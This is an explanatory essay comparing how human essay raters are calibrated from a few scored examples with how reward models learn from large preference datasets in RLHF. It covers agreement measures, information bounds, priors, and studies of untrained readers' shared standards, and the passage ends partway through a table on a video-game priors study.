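# What the training of human raters shows about how much supervision value learning needs

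## The question and the terms it needs

Many institutions need large numbers of people to judge by the same standard. Testing companies hire people to score essays, online platforms hire moderators to apply content rules, and AI laboratories hire annotators to mark which of two chatbot answers is better. All of these people can be called raters, the testing industry's term. Their employers train them before they start, often briefly. Value learning similarly tries to get an AI system to learn the standards by which people judge outcomes and conduct, but it has usually used far more examples than rater training does.

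Two studies show the size of the difference. In *A Comparison of Newly-Trained and Experienced Raters on a Standardized Writing Assessment*, Attali (2016) had new raters score 20 essays and showed them the correct score after each one. Those who passed went on to score much as experienced raters did. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind study, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a conventional system on 200,000 choices between pairs of responses. The choices came from a simulator fitted to real human feedback.

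The two counts behind that ratio of ten thousand to one are not yet comparable, so the ratio does not show how much worse machines are at learning what people want. Attali's raters learned to score essays on a single topic on a six-point scale, whereas the 200,000 prompts in the DeepMind study were all different and covered writing, coding, mathematics and science. The raters had a scoring guide and sample essays open as they scored each essay. They were also adults who had been reading for decades, and the machine had already been through a long training before it received the first choice.

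### How rater calibration works

Rater calibration means training and checking raters until they apply the same standard. One example is the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests national samples of American schoolchildren. The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), which runs NAEP, publishes its calibration procedure almost step by step.

Work on scoring a question starts long before any rater arrives. According to NCES's *NAEP Item Scoring Process*, the people who write a question also draft its rubric, the written description of what earns each score. About 500 students then answer the question in a pilot. A committee of educators and subject specialists compares the draft with real answers and refines it until it separates the score levels properly. Washington State holds a similar meeting, which it calls rangefinding. According to *WCAS Field Test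 Rangefinding Work Group* (2023), a notice from OSPI, the state's education office, educators at the meeting revise the rubrics and approve annotated example papers for three or four sets of answers a day.

Experts also have to agree on scores for the examples. ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021), the manual of a large American testing company, requires a true consensus among several experts, because an example with a doubtful score can mislead raters later. For NAEP, NCES supplies the committee with 200 sample answers per question. The committee uses some as anchor examples, which have an agreed score and show where a level on the scale lies, and puts others into practice sets and tests.

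Raters then train in teams of 10 to 12, on one question at a time. The trainer reads aloud the question and the description of each score level, then takes the team through the anchors, following the order in NCES's *Training Packets* (2008). Next, the raters score one or two practice sets of 10 to 12 answers, each working alone. After each set, the trainer counts how many raters gave each score and may ask someone to defend a score. Under NCES's procedure, the trainer then reveals the correct score for discussion.

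Raters then take a certification test for longer questions and some difficult short ones, scoring two more sets of 10 to 12 answers that experts have already scored. NCES's *Qualifying Sets* (2008) puts the pass mark at 90 per cent exact agreement for two-point questions, 80 per cent for three-point questions and 70 per cent for questions worth more. A rater who fails may get more training, score on probation, or leave the team for that question. Practice and certification together use 30 to 48 scored answers, not counting the anchors.

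Checking continues once real scoring begins. Under NCES's *Backreading* (2008), supervisors aim to review at least 5 per cent of raters' work each day, and a second rater rescores a random share of the answers. ETS recommends mixing in answers with known scores, and in one of its worked examples these make up one in every 20 answers. The main worry is rater drift, which Wendler, Glazer and Cline (2019), in *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test*, describe as change in how raters interpret and use an established standard. Programmes detect drift by having current raters rescore old answers. In the same ETS example, staff investigate when answers that originally scored 2 now average above 2.25 or below 1.75.

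Statisticians and machine-learning researchers use "calibration" in a different sense. They call a forecaster well calibrated if events she gives a 70 per cent probability happen about 70 per cent of the time. A rater can match the experts on every essay and still misjudge how likely she is to be right.

### How preference learning works

Preference learning starts with an annotator who reads a prompt and two responses to it, then marks the better response. The two responses and their label form a preference pair. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that such labels differ from the right answers in a mathematics dataset because people make them under instructions, in a cultural context and often in a hurry, and two reasonable annotators may disagree.

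Researchers usually turn these labels into numbers with the Bradley–Terry model. Zermelo introduced it in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) recount in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. The model assigns each response a hidden number r, its reward, and sets the probability that people choose A over B at

P(A over B) = exp(rA) / (exp(rA) + exp(rB)),

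where exp(r) is the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power r. Suppose A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1. Then exp(2) is 7.39, exp(1) is 2.72, and the probability is 7.39/10.11, or 0.73: people should pick A about 73 times in 100. Rewards of 12 and 11 give 0.73 as well, because only the difference matters.

Developers train a reward model on preference pairs to predict how good a response will seem to people, including responses that nobody has compared. Asghari and colleagues build theirs from a language model by replacing its final part, which chooses the next word, with one that outputs a single number. For each pair, the reward model computes the probability of the choice the annotator made, and training adjusts the model's parameters to raise that probability. The lower the probability, the larger the adjustment. If the annotator in the example picks B, training pushes on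 the gap between the two rewards about 2.7 times as strongly as if she picks A.

The second half of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model against the reward model. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) treats RLHF as the standard approach. The language model writes responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and each update makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Asghari and colleagues also penalise the language model for moving too far from a running average of its earlier versions. The language model learns from the annotators' choices only through the reward model, so it can train on many more responses than anyone labelled.

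The formula is a simplification because it assumes one consistent ranking. Fang and colleagues point out that no set of rewards can reproduce circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats the model as a local approximation and does not claim that human values are literally a single number.

### Order, scale and measures of agreement

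Judging whether training has worked requires a measure of agreement, and the same rater can do well on one common measure and badly on another. As an example, an expert panel and two invented raters score six essays on a six-point scale.

| Essay | Experts | Strict rater | Erratic rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| F | 6 | 5 | 3 |
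| Exact agreement with experts | | 0% | 67% |
| Correlation with experts | | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa with experts | | 0.77 | 0.10 |

Exact agreement is the share of items on which two scores are identical. It is easy to explain but depends heavily on the scale, and ETS notes that it tends to be higher when there are few score points. Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. It stays the same if one rater scores every item higher by the same amount, which is why *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026) warns that correlations "do not establish agreement".

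Quadratic weighted kappa corrects for chance and penalises large disagreements most; 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. It is the most common measure in the studies that *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025) brings together. The formula is

κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ), with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)²/(N − 1)².

Here i and j are the two raters' scores and N is the number of score levels. O is the share of items that received each combination of scores, and E is the share expected by chance if each rater kept the same overall mix of scores. The strict rater is always one point off, so the average squared gap is 1. Pairing the experts' scores with that rater's scores at random would give an average squared gap of 4.33. The divisor (N − 1)² cancels out, so kappa is 1 − 1/4.33, or 0.77.

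That result deserves some suspicion. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) counts values above 0.70 as substantial agreement, and the strict rater's value is above 0.70 even though none of that rater's scores are correct.

The strict rater agrees with the experts on order (which essays are better than which) and differs only in scale (where the boundaries between scores lie). Testing staff call a steady tendency to score low severity. Stemler (2004), in *A Comparison of Consensus, Consistency, and Measurement Approaches to Estimating Interrater Reliability*, observes that a constant difference of this kind is easy to correct by adding the same number of points to each score. No such adjustment helps the erratic rater, who ranks one of the weakest essays first and the best one near the bottom.

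Preference pairs show which response is better and, through the choice probabilities, something about how much better, but they don't show where one level of quality ends and the next begins. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so a poem and a computer program that both receive a reward of 3 need not be equally good, or good enough. A rater who learns from scored essays therefore gets information that a reward model doesn't get from comparisons alone.

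### What "how much supervision" can mean

Supervision is everything people supply to convey a standard: labels, corrections, written rules, explanations and examples. The simplest way to measure it is to count labels, but the count depends on what it covers. A NAEP rater trains on 30 to 48 scored answers for one question. NCES lists 282 mathematics questions for 2022. If each has 10 to 48 scored answers, depending on the number of practice sets and whether there is a certification test, the training sets for all of them would hold about 2,800 to 13,500. That total is much closer to the size of a preference dataset than 20 is.

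Labels also differ in how much information they carry. A choice between two responses conveys at most one bit, and a score on a six-point scale at most 2.6 bits. Twenty scores therefore carry at most 52 bits and the DeepMind choices at most 200,000, which lowers the ratio to about four thousand to one. Noise lowers it further, though it affects essay scores too. Where people choose A 73 times in 100, even someone who knew the standard perfectly could not predict a given label with certainty, and the label carries at most 0.16 bits about the standard. A well-chosen pair provides more information than a random one, which partly explains how Asghari and colleagues matched the 200,000-label result with fewer than 20,000 labels.

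Written guidance can replace many labels. One rubric in the ETS manual awards 2 points for accurately presenting two pieces of evidence, 1 for one piece and 0 for none. Someone who can recognise a piece of evidence could score most answers from that sentence, whereas a learner given only scored answers would first have to work out that the score depends on evidence. In basic preference learning, the annotators read the instructions, but the reward model gets only their choices.

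A learner's prior is what it knows or assumes before the counted supervision begins, and neither count in the opening comparison includes it. NCES requires its raters to hold a bachelor's degree and prefers those with teaching or scoring experience. They already know a language, have had years of schooling and have heard other people's opinions about good and bad writing all their lives. The reward model in the DeepMind study began as a language model with about nine billion parameters that had already been trained on large amounts of text and then on example responses. Only its final part started from random values.

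### Two readings of the gap

One explanation of the gap is that machines learn values inefficiently. Unlike people, current algorithms cannot learn a standard from a few cases, so laboratories buy most of their labels to make up for weak methods. If this is right, better methods should bring the number of labels machines need closer to the number people need, and a few dozen good examples might eventually be enough to teach a machine an important standard.

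The rival explanation is that raters need few examples because they already share most of the standard. Calibration would then settle only the rest, such as where a 3 ends and a 4 begins, along with some local rules. Twenty essays would be enough for that, but the amount of supervision behind the shared standard, which parents, teachers and books supplied over decades, would be unknown and possibly enormous. A machine without that background would have to get it from somewhere, while a machine that had picked up much of it from text might need about as few examples as a person does.

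If short training works mainly because people share a background, untrained people should already rank items in much the same order, and short training should fail where the standard departs from common sense. If it works mainly because people learn efficiently, they should pick up an unfamiliar or even arbitrary standard about as quickly as a familiar one.

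## Theory: what a small number of examples can teach

Twenty scores on a six-point scale reach their limit of 52 bits (20 × log₂ 6) only if the trainee has no idea which score is coming. In Attali's study, experienced raters gave scores of 1 to 6 to about 1, 9, 30, 42, 17 and 2 per cent of essays. A trainee who expects that mix knows in advance that most scores will be 3 or 4. The 20 correct scores then convey about 39 bits, roughly what a computer uses to store a five-letter word. (The worked figures here and below are original calculations unless they come with a source.)

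Whether 39 bits is enough depends on what the trainee still has to learn. If she must rank 100 new essays from worst to best and has no idea how to judge them, there are 100 × 99 × 98 × … × 1 possible orders, and picking out one takes about 525 bits. If she already ranks essays exactly as the experts do, she only has to learn their scale. A six-point scale has five cut-points, or boundaries between scores. These can be placed in a row of 100 essays in about 72 million ways, and picking out one takes only 26 bits.

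Twenty scores can therefore be enough to teach the scale, but they are far too few to teach the order. If the 20 examples are evenly spaced along the shared order and include every score, the trainee can place each cut-point halfway between the examples on either side of it. At most two essays per cut-point then get the wrong score, so she scores at least 90 of the 100 correctly and is off by one point on the rest.

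Real raters fall between these two cases. Their rankings agree only in part, and anyone who can read finds some orders of 100 essays more plausible than others. Still, any information a rater needs beyond those 39 bits has to come from another source, such as the scoring guide. At a common estimate of one bit per letter of English, a 300-word guide contains more than 1,000 bits, but only for a reader who already knows what terms like "well organised" mean.

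### How many standards 20 examples can separate

The information limit is an upper limit on how much a set of examples can teach. Learning theory also gives numbers of examples that are guaranteed to be enough, however difficult the problem is. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) describes the usual aim, which is for the learner to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a rule whose error rate is less than ε above that of the best available rule.

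Imagine a trainee with a list of candidate standards, one of which is exactly right. She crosses out every candidate that gets an example wrong. A candidate that misjudges more than a share ε of all essays survives one random example with probability below 1 − ε. It survives m examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). With |H| candidates on the list, the chance that any bad one survives is below |H|e^(−εm). Requiring that chance to be at most δ gives

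m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's *Understanding Machine Learning* is a standard textbook on such bounds. Suppose a trainee sees 20 examples and may get up to a quarter of scores wrong (ε = 0.25), with a 5 per cent risk of doing worse (δ = 0.05). Then ln|H| can be at most 20 × 0.25 − ln(1/0.05) ≈ 2.0, which allows about seven candidates.

A person may well learn more than that from 20 essays, because the bound gives a sufficient number of examples, not a necessary one. Using the exact (1 − ε)^m instead of the rounder e^(−εm) raises the figure from seven candidates to 15. Twenty six-way scores can form 6²⁰ patterns, about 3.7 quadrillion, so if every candidate standard produced a different pattern, 20 essays would single out the right one from that many. A looser tolerance also lets the guarantee cover more candidates. Attali's trainees could pass with only half of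 their scores exactly right, and at ε = 0.5 the guarantee covers about 1,100 candidates.

The bound also assumes that every label is correct. Diochnos describes the simplest kind of noise, in which each two-way label, such as pass or fail, flips independently with probability η. The right standard then disagrees with a share η of the labels, and a candidate with a true error rate of ε disagrees with η + (1 − 2η)ε of them. As long as η is below one half, the right standard still has fewer mismatches on average, but by a smaller margin than without noise. The trainee can no longer rule out a candidate after one mismatch, so she must count each candidate's mismatches and compare the totals.

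With one label in ten wrong, a lead of 25 percentage points falls to 20. Under Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true average, guaranteeing a choice among seven standards then requires about 280 labels, compared with 20 when the labels are known to be clean. Most of the increase comes from having to compare totals, since that method requires about 180 labels even if none of them is wrong. Lecture notes from the University of Washington show that when no candidate fits perfectly, the guaranteed limit on the gap between error on the examples and error on new items shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes about four times as many.

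Choosing examples well reduces the number needed. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, study a learner that picks which pairs of responses people will compare. Earlier methods often pick the pairs whose reward difference is least precisely estimated. Zhao and Jun point out that an imprecise estimate does no harm if its whole plausible range lies on one side of zero, because it is then already clear which response is better. Their method uses its labels on pairs where either response could still be the better one, which tend to be near-ties. The number of labels it needs therefore depends on the problem at hand and not only on the worst case. In essay scoring, the equivalent of a near-tie is an essay close to a cut-point.

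### What a prior is worth

Real learners find some standards much more likely than others, but crossing candidates off a list treats them all alike. An efficient code assigns short codewords to likely messages, much as Morse code uses the shortest signals for the most common letters. Under such a code, a standard that a learner gives prior probability P takes log₂(1/P) bits to specify, which is its description length for that learner.

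A matching version of the bound replaces ln|H| with ln(1/P). With a 25 per cent error rate, a 5 per cent risk and clean labels, it gives the following numbers.

| Prior probability of the right standard | Description length | Examples that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 7 | 2.8 bits | 20 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 bits | 40 |
| 1 in 1 million | 20 bits | 68 |
| 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ | 100 bits | 290 |

An English teacher might consider the experts' standard one of a handful of obvious possibilities, while someone who had never read an essay might rank it behind a million others. Even if both use the same method on the same examples, the guarantee requires more than three times as many for the second person. Because different priors alone can produce a difference in label counts, such a difference doesn't by itself show that one learner is less efficient.

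Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, illustrate the problem with a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. People assume the student wanted small classes rather than a university that comes earlier in the alphabet. A standard preference model treats every difference between the options as an equally plausible reason for the choice.

Wojtowicz and colleagues supplied that missing prior in their experiments. About 450 people made 20 choices each between responses to moral dilemmas, and another 449 chose between films. The preference model represented each option with 4,096 numbers, far too many to weigh properly from 20 choices. The researchers asked a language model why someone might choose each option and condensed its answers into ten named dimensions, such as privacy or emotional depth. The preference model then learned only how much each person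 cared about those ten. Its predictions of choices it had not seen were 8.1 percentage points more accurate for dilemmas and 6.8 points more accurate for films than those of a model restricted to ten random directions. Both models were trained on the same number of labels, so the gain came from the prior, which was supplied by a language model trained on text.

In other groups, the model described its guesses about participants' preferences in words, and participants could correct them. This helped most when the model had few choices to learn from. When people could only accept or remove guesses about their taste in films, they preferred the resulting summaries, but accuracy did not improve.

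A prior can also connect values, so that a learner can use evidence about one to infer something about another. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that the usual single reward number discards this structure, which could help value learning scale. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, looked for such connections in four language models. They trained each model on one value at a time, using 4,000 preference pairs per value in one set of experiments, and measured how its behaviour changed on 66 values. Similarity between the model's internal representations of two values predicted how far training on one would shift the other, with a rank correlation of 0.45, compared with 0.05 for similarity between the values' written descriptions.

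The models' internal maps of the 66 values were also similar, with an average correlation of 0.84 between models. Liu and colleagues treat this as initial evidence that different models share a value space. A shared map could reduce the number of labels needed, but agreement among models does not show that the map matches the one people use. Where it does not match, the connections between values also spread mistakes. Liu and colleagues cite work in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories.

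### What choices alone cannot settle

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a case in which more data does not make up for a weak prior, as it usually would. They imagine a machine that has a complete description of what a person would do in every situation and must infer what that person values. They explain the behaviour using a reward function R, which describes what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The machine has access only to the resulting behaviour, p(R).

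Any reward function at all can fit that result if the planner is chosen to suit it. Someone who loses every game of chess may be a bad player who wants to win or an excellent player who wants to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann give three extreme explanations that fit any behaviour whatsoever:

- The person wants nothing and follows a fixed set of actions.
- The person wants only to perform exactly the actions that he or she does perform, and plans perfectly.
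- The person wants to avoid performing exactly those actions, and always picks the worst option.

Scientists normally reject such explanations by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and they show that preferring simpler explanations does not help here. All three extreme explanations are close to the simplest possible, because a short program can build each one from the behaviour itself. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds only a few instructions, so a sensible account of a person's values is about as simple as its opposite. They also conjecture that any sensible account is more complicated than the extreme ones, because it must specify details such as how strongly an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate and for wine.

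That conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. A sensible account could be very complicated and still be the shortest way to generate very complicated behaviour. Ruling this out requires showing that a shorter way exists, which a list of human biases does not do. However, this objection does not rule out the reversed account, which is about as simple as the sensible one, however long the sensible one is.

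Another objection is that the same argument would make simplicity useless in physics, a conclusion few people accept. A physicist could also explain the history of the universe with trivial laws and starting conditions that already contain every later event. Armstrong's follow-up, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, answers that physical theories with identical predictions are interchangeable in practice, but accounts of a person's preferences can make identical predictions and still imply different actions for a machine built to help that person.

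This reply also limits the problem to programs that have to do better than the experts, or to judge cases in which the experts would make mistakes. A program that only has to reproduce expert scores doesn't need an account of why the experts gave them.

Rater training avoids most of the difficulty because the trainer presents the scores as correct and the trainee believes it. Preference learning with the Bradley–Terry model makes a similar assumption, that people choose the better response more often than the worse one. Without that assumption, the same labels would also fit annotators who reliably picked the response they thought worse. The assumption rules out this reversal, but it does not separate values from consistent biases. If annotators favour long answers, their choices alone cannot show whether they value length or are misled by it.

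People routinely agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people "must be using shared priors, beyond simplicity, that are not learned from observations." This supports the view that human raters start with much in common, but it does not show how much, because ruling out a complete reversal takes only one bit of information, while a full account of human bias might take a great many.

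### Shared concepts and shared values

People may share the concepts they use to describe a situation. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, give the example of Alice, who wants coffee and would much rather go to a bakery than to a fast-food restaurant. The only way to the bakery is through a building that is unlocked, but Alice does not know that it is, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who knows that the building is unlocked, and assumes that Alice knows it too, will conclude that she prefers fast food.

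Rane and colleagues turned this into a set of grid mazes with a better goal, a worse goal and shortcuts that some walkers did not notice. In two of the three mazes, a walker who missed the shortcuts could not reach the better goal. A program that inferred only rewards concluded with high confidence that such a walker preferred the worse one. A program that also accounted for what the walker understood got the preference right, although the walker had reached the better goal only once. The researchers then showed the same routes to 100 people, whose answers were much closer to the second program's.

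Rane and colleagues bound the loss that this kind of error can cause. Their bound multiplies the difference between the real situation and the person's understanding of it by the largest reward and by γ/(1 − γ)², where γ is the weight of each step's reward relative to the one before. This last factor is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99, so the potential loss is greatest for people who plan far ahead. In *Concept Alignment* (2024), Rane and colleagues argue more generally that people and machines need to align their concepts before they can try to align their values.

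A mismatch in concepts also makes each example less informative. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, imagine a teacher who describes a new object by saying, again and again, which of two familiar objects it resembles more. The student interprets each answer using his own sense of similarity. If the two of them disagree on a share ε of such comparisons, each useful bit takes at least 1/C answers, where

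C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε).

At 10 per cent disagreement the student needs 1.9 times as many answers as a student who agrees perfectly, at 27 per cent 6.3 times as many, and at 40 per cent 34 times as many. At 50 per cent the answers teach him nothing. Beyond that point they become useful again, because a student who knows that he usually disagrees can reverse what he hears. (The same formula gives the 0.16 bits in a preference label when people choose one response 73 times in 100.)

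Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested the prediction on 491 image-recognition models, using more than 425,000 human judgements of how similar two pictures are. The models whose representations best matched these judgements learned new categories far better than average ones, whether they had one example per category or 80. The least human-like models also did better than those in the middle, as the formula predicts. Human-like representations are therefore often sufficient for learning picture categories from a few examples, but they are not necessary.

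A learner's representations may matter more when it is learning a human judgement. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, had people rate the morality of 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. They gave a simple learning program a fixed table of similarities between the actions, taken from one of a range of language models. The program learned from feedback on 25 of the actions and then chose among the other 25. It estimated the morality of an unfamiliar action from the ratings of similar ones, so a poor table led it to generalise from the wrong cases.

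Programs with more human-like tables chose better actions on average, both while learning and afterwards, and made fewer immoral choices. In simulations with artificial scores, a program with a sufficiently inaccurate table did worse than one that had no table and treated each action separately. The program could receive up to 1,000 rounds of noisy feedback on the 25 labeled actions, so the experiment does not show that 25 labels are enough. The ratings also came only from English-speaking internet users in the United States.

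Wynn and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten kinds of judgement, including honesty and fairness, and found much the same pattern for all of them except difficulty. A more human-like table did not significantly help to predict how difficult unfamiliar actions would be. The researchers suspect this is because difficulty depends on each person's own abilities.

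## Studies of what people share before any training

*Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (Diederich, French and Carlton, 1961) found that untrained readers disagreed widely when grading the same essays. The 53 readers were English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers and business executives, and they graded 300 papers by college freshmen on a nine-point scale. The researchers gave them no common standard, because they wanted to see how opinions differ when nobody controls the grading. Every paper got at least five different grades, and 94 per cent got seven, eight or all nine. If rater training could be short because people already share most of the standard, untrained readers should put essays in much the same order, but these readers agreed much less than that.

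Those figures make the disagreement look worse than it was, because the number of different grades a paper gets tends to rise with the number of readers. If grades had a standard deviation of 2 points and any two readers' grades correlated at 0.7, 53 readers would still give a middling paper about six different grades.

The median correlation between readers, which does not depend on the number of readers, was low, at 0.31. If grades follow a bell curve, two readers with that correlation would agree on which of two random papers was better about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The average correlation ranged from 0.22 among business executives to 0.41 among English teachers, or about 57 and 63 per cent agreement by the same conversion.

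### What the 1961 readers had in common

Diederich and colleagues used factor analysis, which looks for a few common patterns behind many correlations, and found five groups of readers. One group cared most about ideas, and the others about form, style, mechanics (such as spelling and punctuation) or wording. These "schools of thought" accounted for most of the systematic differences in standards, but more than half of the variation in grades came from random error or individual readers' preferences. The readers also shared a substantial core of agreement about which papers were better.

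The differences between professions suggest that this core was a single standard. If readers share one standard and differ only in how closely they follow it, the correlation between two of them is the product of their correlations with that standard. English teachers would then correlate with it at √0.41, or 0.64, and business executives at √0.22, or 0.47. An executive should therefore correlate with an English teacher at about 0.30, higher than the 0.22 between two executives. Diederich and colleagues found that readers in each field agreed slightly better with the English teachers than with one another. If each profession had its own standard, readers should have agreed best with others in their own field.

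Torgerson and Green (1950), in *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*, found a similar pattern among 20 readers of 38 essays. One large factor was common to all the readers' scores. They also found three weak group factors, which might have been due to chance.

A correlation of 0.31 can also understate how much of a standard people share, because readers are inconsistent with themselves. Suppose a reader's grades would correlate at 0.60 with her own grades for the same papers a month later. The correlation between two readers' underlying standards would then be 0.31/0.60, or 0.52. Without random error, they would agree on about 67 per cent of pairs and still disagree on about a third. The 0.60 is only an assumption, and Diederich and colleagues give a combined total for error and personal preference without separating the two.

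### Averaging instead of training

British examiners dealt with disagreement among readers by combining their marks. *Holistic Scoring of Written Discourse To 1985* (Haswell and Elliot, 2019) describes a study from about 1934 in which ten experienced teachers marked 75 essays by general impression, without a marking scheme. The total of their marks was more reliable than one teacher's mark. In 1940 Devon began using this method in its secondary school entrance examination. Four teachers quickly and independently read each of about 2,500 essays, and the examiner averaged their scores. Readers under this system had little or no training, and examiners seldom gave them rubrics or anchor essays.

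The Spearman–Brown formula shows why averaging works. If two readers correlate at r, the average of k readers has a reliability of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

This is the expected correlation with the average of another k readers of the same kind. The table applies the formula to the 1961 median and to an imaginary group whose members share almost nothing.

| Readers averaged | Reliability if two readers correlate at 0.31 | Reliability if two readers correlate at 0.05 |
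|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| 53 | 0.96 | 0.74 |

A second panel of 53 people like Diederich's would therefore rank the papers almost exactly as the first did, because errors and personal preferences largely cancel out when there are many readers. The average then mostly reflects what the readers have in common, even if that is only a small part of each person's judgement. A reliable average is therefore weak evidence of a strong shared standard. As the right-hand column shows, people who agree on barely more than half of all pairs can still reach a reliability of 0.74 if there are enough of them.

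An individual reader agrees more closely with the average than with another individual reader. In the 1961 case, a reader would correlate with the ideal average at √0.31, or 0.56, and would agree with it on about 69 per cent of pairs. It is therefore easier for a trainee to match an expert panel's average than to match a single expert.

### Comparative judgement

Comparative judgement also relies on averaging, but does not use a rating scale. A judge sees two pieces of work and says only which is better, so she does not need to learn what earns a 3 or a 4. The organisers collect many choices from many judges, usually on randomly selected pairs, and fit the Bradley–Terry model, which reward models also use, to give each piece a score.

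In *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025) reanalysed the original choices from 101 judging sessions. About three quarters of the sessions came from education research. In others, people compared cold-brew coffees or pictures taken by spacecraft. The typical session had 40 pieces and 22 judges, and a typical judge made 42 comparisons. The judges were experts in some sessions and novices or members of the public in others.

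The most widely reported measure of reliability is the scale separation reliability, the share of the variation in scores that does not come from estimation error:

(SD² − MSE) / SD².

SD² is the variance of the estimated scores, and MSE is the average of their squared standard errors. If the scores have a variance of 4 and an MSE of 0.4, the reliability is 0.90. The median reliability across the 101 sessions was 0.91.

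A second method tests agreement between people more directly. The researcher randomly divides the judges into two groups, calculates separate scores from each group's choices, and correlates the two sets. Kinnear and colleagues did this 100 times for each session and took the median, called the split-half reliability. The median across sessions was 0.79, lower than the other measure partly because each group supplies only half of the choices. The Spearman–Brown formula gives an estimate of 0.88 for the full panel, close to the other measure.

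Reliability depends heavily on how many comparisons each piece appears in. An earlier review of 49 education assessments, which Kinnear and colleagues cite, found that 10 to 14 comparisons per piece gave a reliability of 0.70, and 26 to 37 gave 0.90. Some organisers use software that picks each new pair based on earlier choices, but this inflates the scale separation reliability. Among sessions with fewer than 52 comparisons per piece, it averaged 0.92 with such software and 0.85 without it.

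Individual judges can disagree often even when a panel's majority choice is stable. Suppose each judge has a 73 per cent chance of choosing essay A over essay B. Two judges will make different choices about 39 per cent of the time, but a majority of 21 judges will favour A about 99 times in 100.

### Whether comparative judgement contradicts the 1961 study

Comparative judgement's figure of 0.91 does not by itself overturn the 1961 result of 0.31, because the first describes a whole panel and the second compares one reader with another. A fairer comparison would be how many decisions each method needs to reach the same reliability.

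With readers like those of 1961, a paper needs between five and six grades to reach a reliability of 0.70 and about 20 to reach 0.90. In comparative judgement, each choice covers two pieces, so the 10 to 14 comparisons per piece needed for 0.70 amount to five to seven choices for each piece in the set. Reaching 0.90 takes 13 to 19 choices per piece. The two methods therefore need roughly the same number of decisions. The pieces and judges differed, so the match is only approximate, but comparative judgement can reach high reliability without people agreeing much better than Diederich's readers did.

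Part of the conflict remains, because both methods depend on which pieces people judge. According to *Comparative judgement in education research*, more varied pieces give more reliable results. Almost anyone can tell a fluent essay from one that is barely readable, so a set that includes both will produce high agreement. Yet Diederich's freshmen varied widely in ability, and agreement among their readers reached only 0.31. A panel's reliability on a varied set is also weak evidence that its members agree on close cases, which raters have to decide whenever an essay falls near the boundary between two scores.

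The scale separation reliability can also hide differences between judges. The formula treats every choice as separate evidence, even when one judge with unusual tastes made dozens of them. In one session with nine novice judges, the scale separation reliability was 0.76, but the split-half reliability was 0.26. Kinnear and colleagues suggest that differences of opinion between so few judges may explain this gap. They recommend aiming for a scale separation reliability of at least 0.8, because 32 of the 35 simulated half-panels above that level also had a split-half reliability above 0.7.

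People also seem to share some kinds of judgement less than others. Three sessions had a scale separation reliability below 0.8 despite more than 100 comparisons per piece, and in all three, ordinary consumers compared food or drink (coffee, ice cream and pizza). The researchers who ran those sessions noted that consumers often disagree about which foods they like. A fourth session, on cola, had higher reliability, but its judges made ten comparisons each instead of three or five, which may account for part of the difference. A short training might be able to rely on people already ranking essays similarly, but it could not do the same for pizza.

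### A video game without familiar meanings

Agreement among untrained people shows that they share something, but not that it helps them learn quickly. To test that, researchers can take the shared knowledge away and measure how much slower people become. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) did this with a simple game in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*. Players had to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. Nobody told them the goal.

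The researchers made several versions of the game with the same layout, rewards and shortest route, but different pictures or ways of moving. A separate group of 120 people played each version, so nobody could benefit from having played another.

| What the researchers changed | Average time to finish (minutes) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 |
| Ladders looked normal but needed an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 |
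| Plain blocks replaced the pictures of objects | 4.3 |
| Textures hid which areas were empty, solid or climbable | 4.7 |
| Pictures had misleading meanings, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 |
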